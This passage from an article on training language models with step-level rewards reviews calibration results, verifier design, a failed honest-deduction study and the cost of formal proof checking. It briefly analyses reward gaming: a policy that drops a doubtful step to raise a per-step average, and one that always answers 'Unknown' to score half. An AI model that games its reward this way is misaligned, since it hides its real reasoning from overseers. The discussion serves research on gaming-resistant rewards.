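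After this training, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors stated with confidence above 0.7 dropped from 88.6% to 3.9%.

One could apply the same formula to individual steps, although Guo and colleagues did not test this. If the policy states its true confidence in each step, and the verifier judges each step assuming the earlier ones are right, a step that is right with probability q earns q² on average. That is 0.90 for each safe step in the five-step example and 0.36 for the ratio. If the total is always divided by five, the full chain earns 0.794, while a chain that leaves out the ratio earns 0.722, even if the verifier doesn't notice the omission.

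This works only with the fixed denominator. If the reward were averaged over the number of steps written, leaving out the ratio would raise the score to 0.903, because even an honestly stated doubt would lower the average.

### A negative result on honest deduction

Rewarding steps does not always help, even when the rules are clear. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* calls a model honest if it states a conclusion only when the premises imply it and abstains otherwise. None of the paper's process rewards, described earlier, worked.

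The problems seem well suited to step rewards. In one set, sentences relate the prices of different dishes, and the model must work from a known price to the one asked for. The researchers removed a necessary relation from half the problems, making "Unknown" the right answer to those. A policy that always answers "Unknown" is right half the time without reasoning, much like one that marks every response as uncertain.

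Before training, three small models solved almost none of the answerable price problems that required more than six links. A step reward can only reinforce chains that the policy writes, and there may have been too few good ones. The method that did work, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to every group of rollouts. Its success fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the way the rewards divided and scored the steps could also have caused the failures.

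### What formal checking costs and covers

The checks add little training time or expense. PROOF-R1 took about 3% longer to train than GRPO with an outcome reward. A full StepGap run made about 72,000 calls to a commercial language model, which cost around $22.

Translation into formal language is a bigger obstacle. ProverQA supplies a formal version of every premise, and both PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 rely on it. In the fraction problem, someone would first have to translate the words into equations. If the policy did the translation and wrote 1/2 for 2/5, the prover would accept everything that followed from the mistake. If the correct premises were fixed in advance, the prover would reject the same mistake because no premise supports it.

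Formal checks also need rules that cover the arguments people use. Zhang and colleagues tested PROOF-R1 on 51 human-written problems, again with formal premises. They had to add seven families of rules. Of the stronger model's steps, 59.7% passed, compared with 94.4% on ProverQA.

Questions about people and events often have no agreed formal version. Developers then have to use checkers that read ordinary language, such as StepGap's, and accept many more mistakes about which steps are missing.
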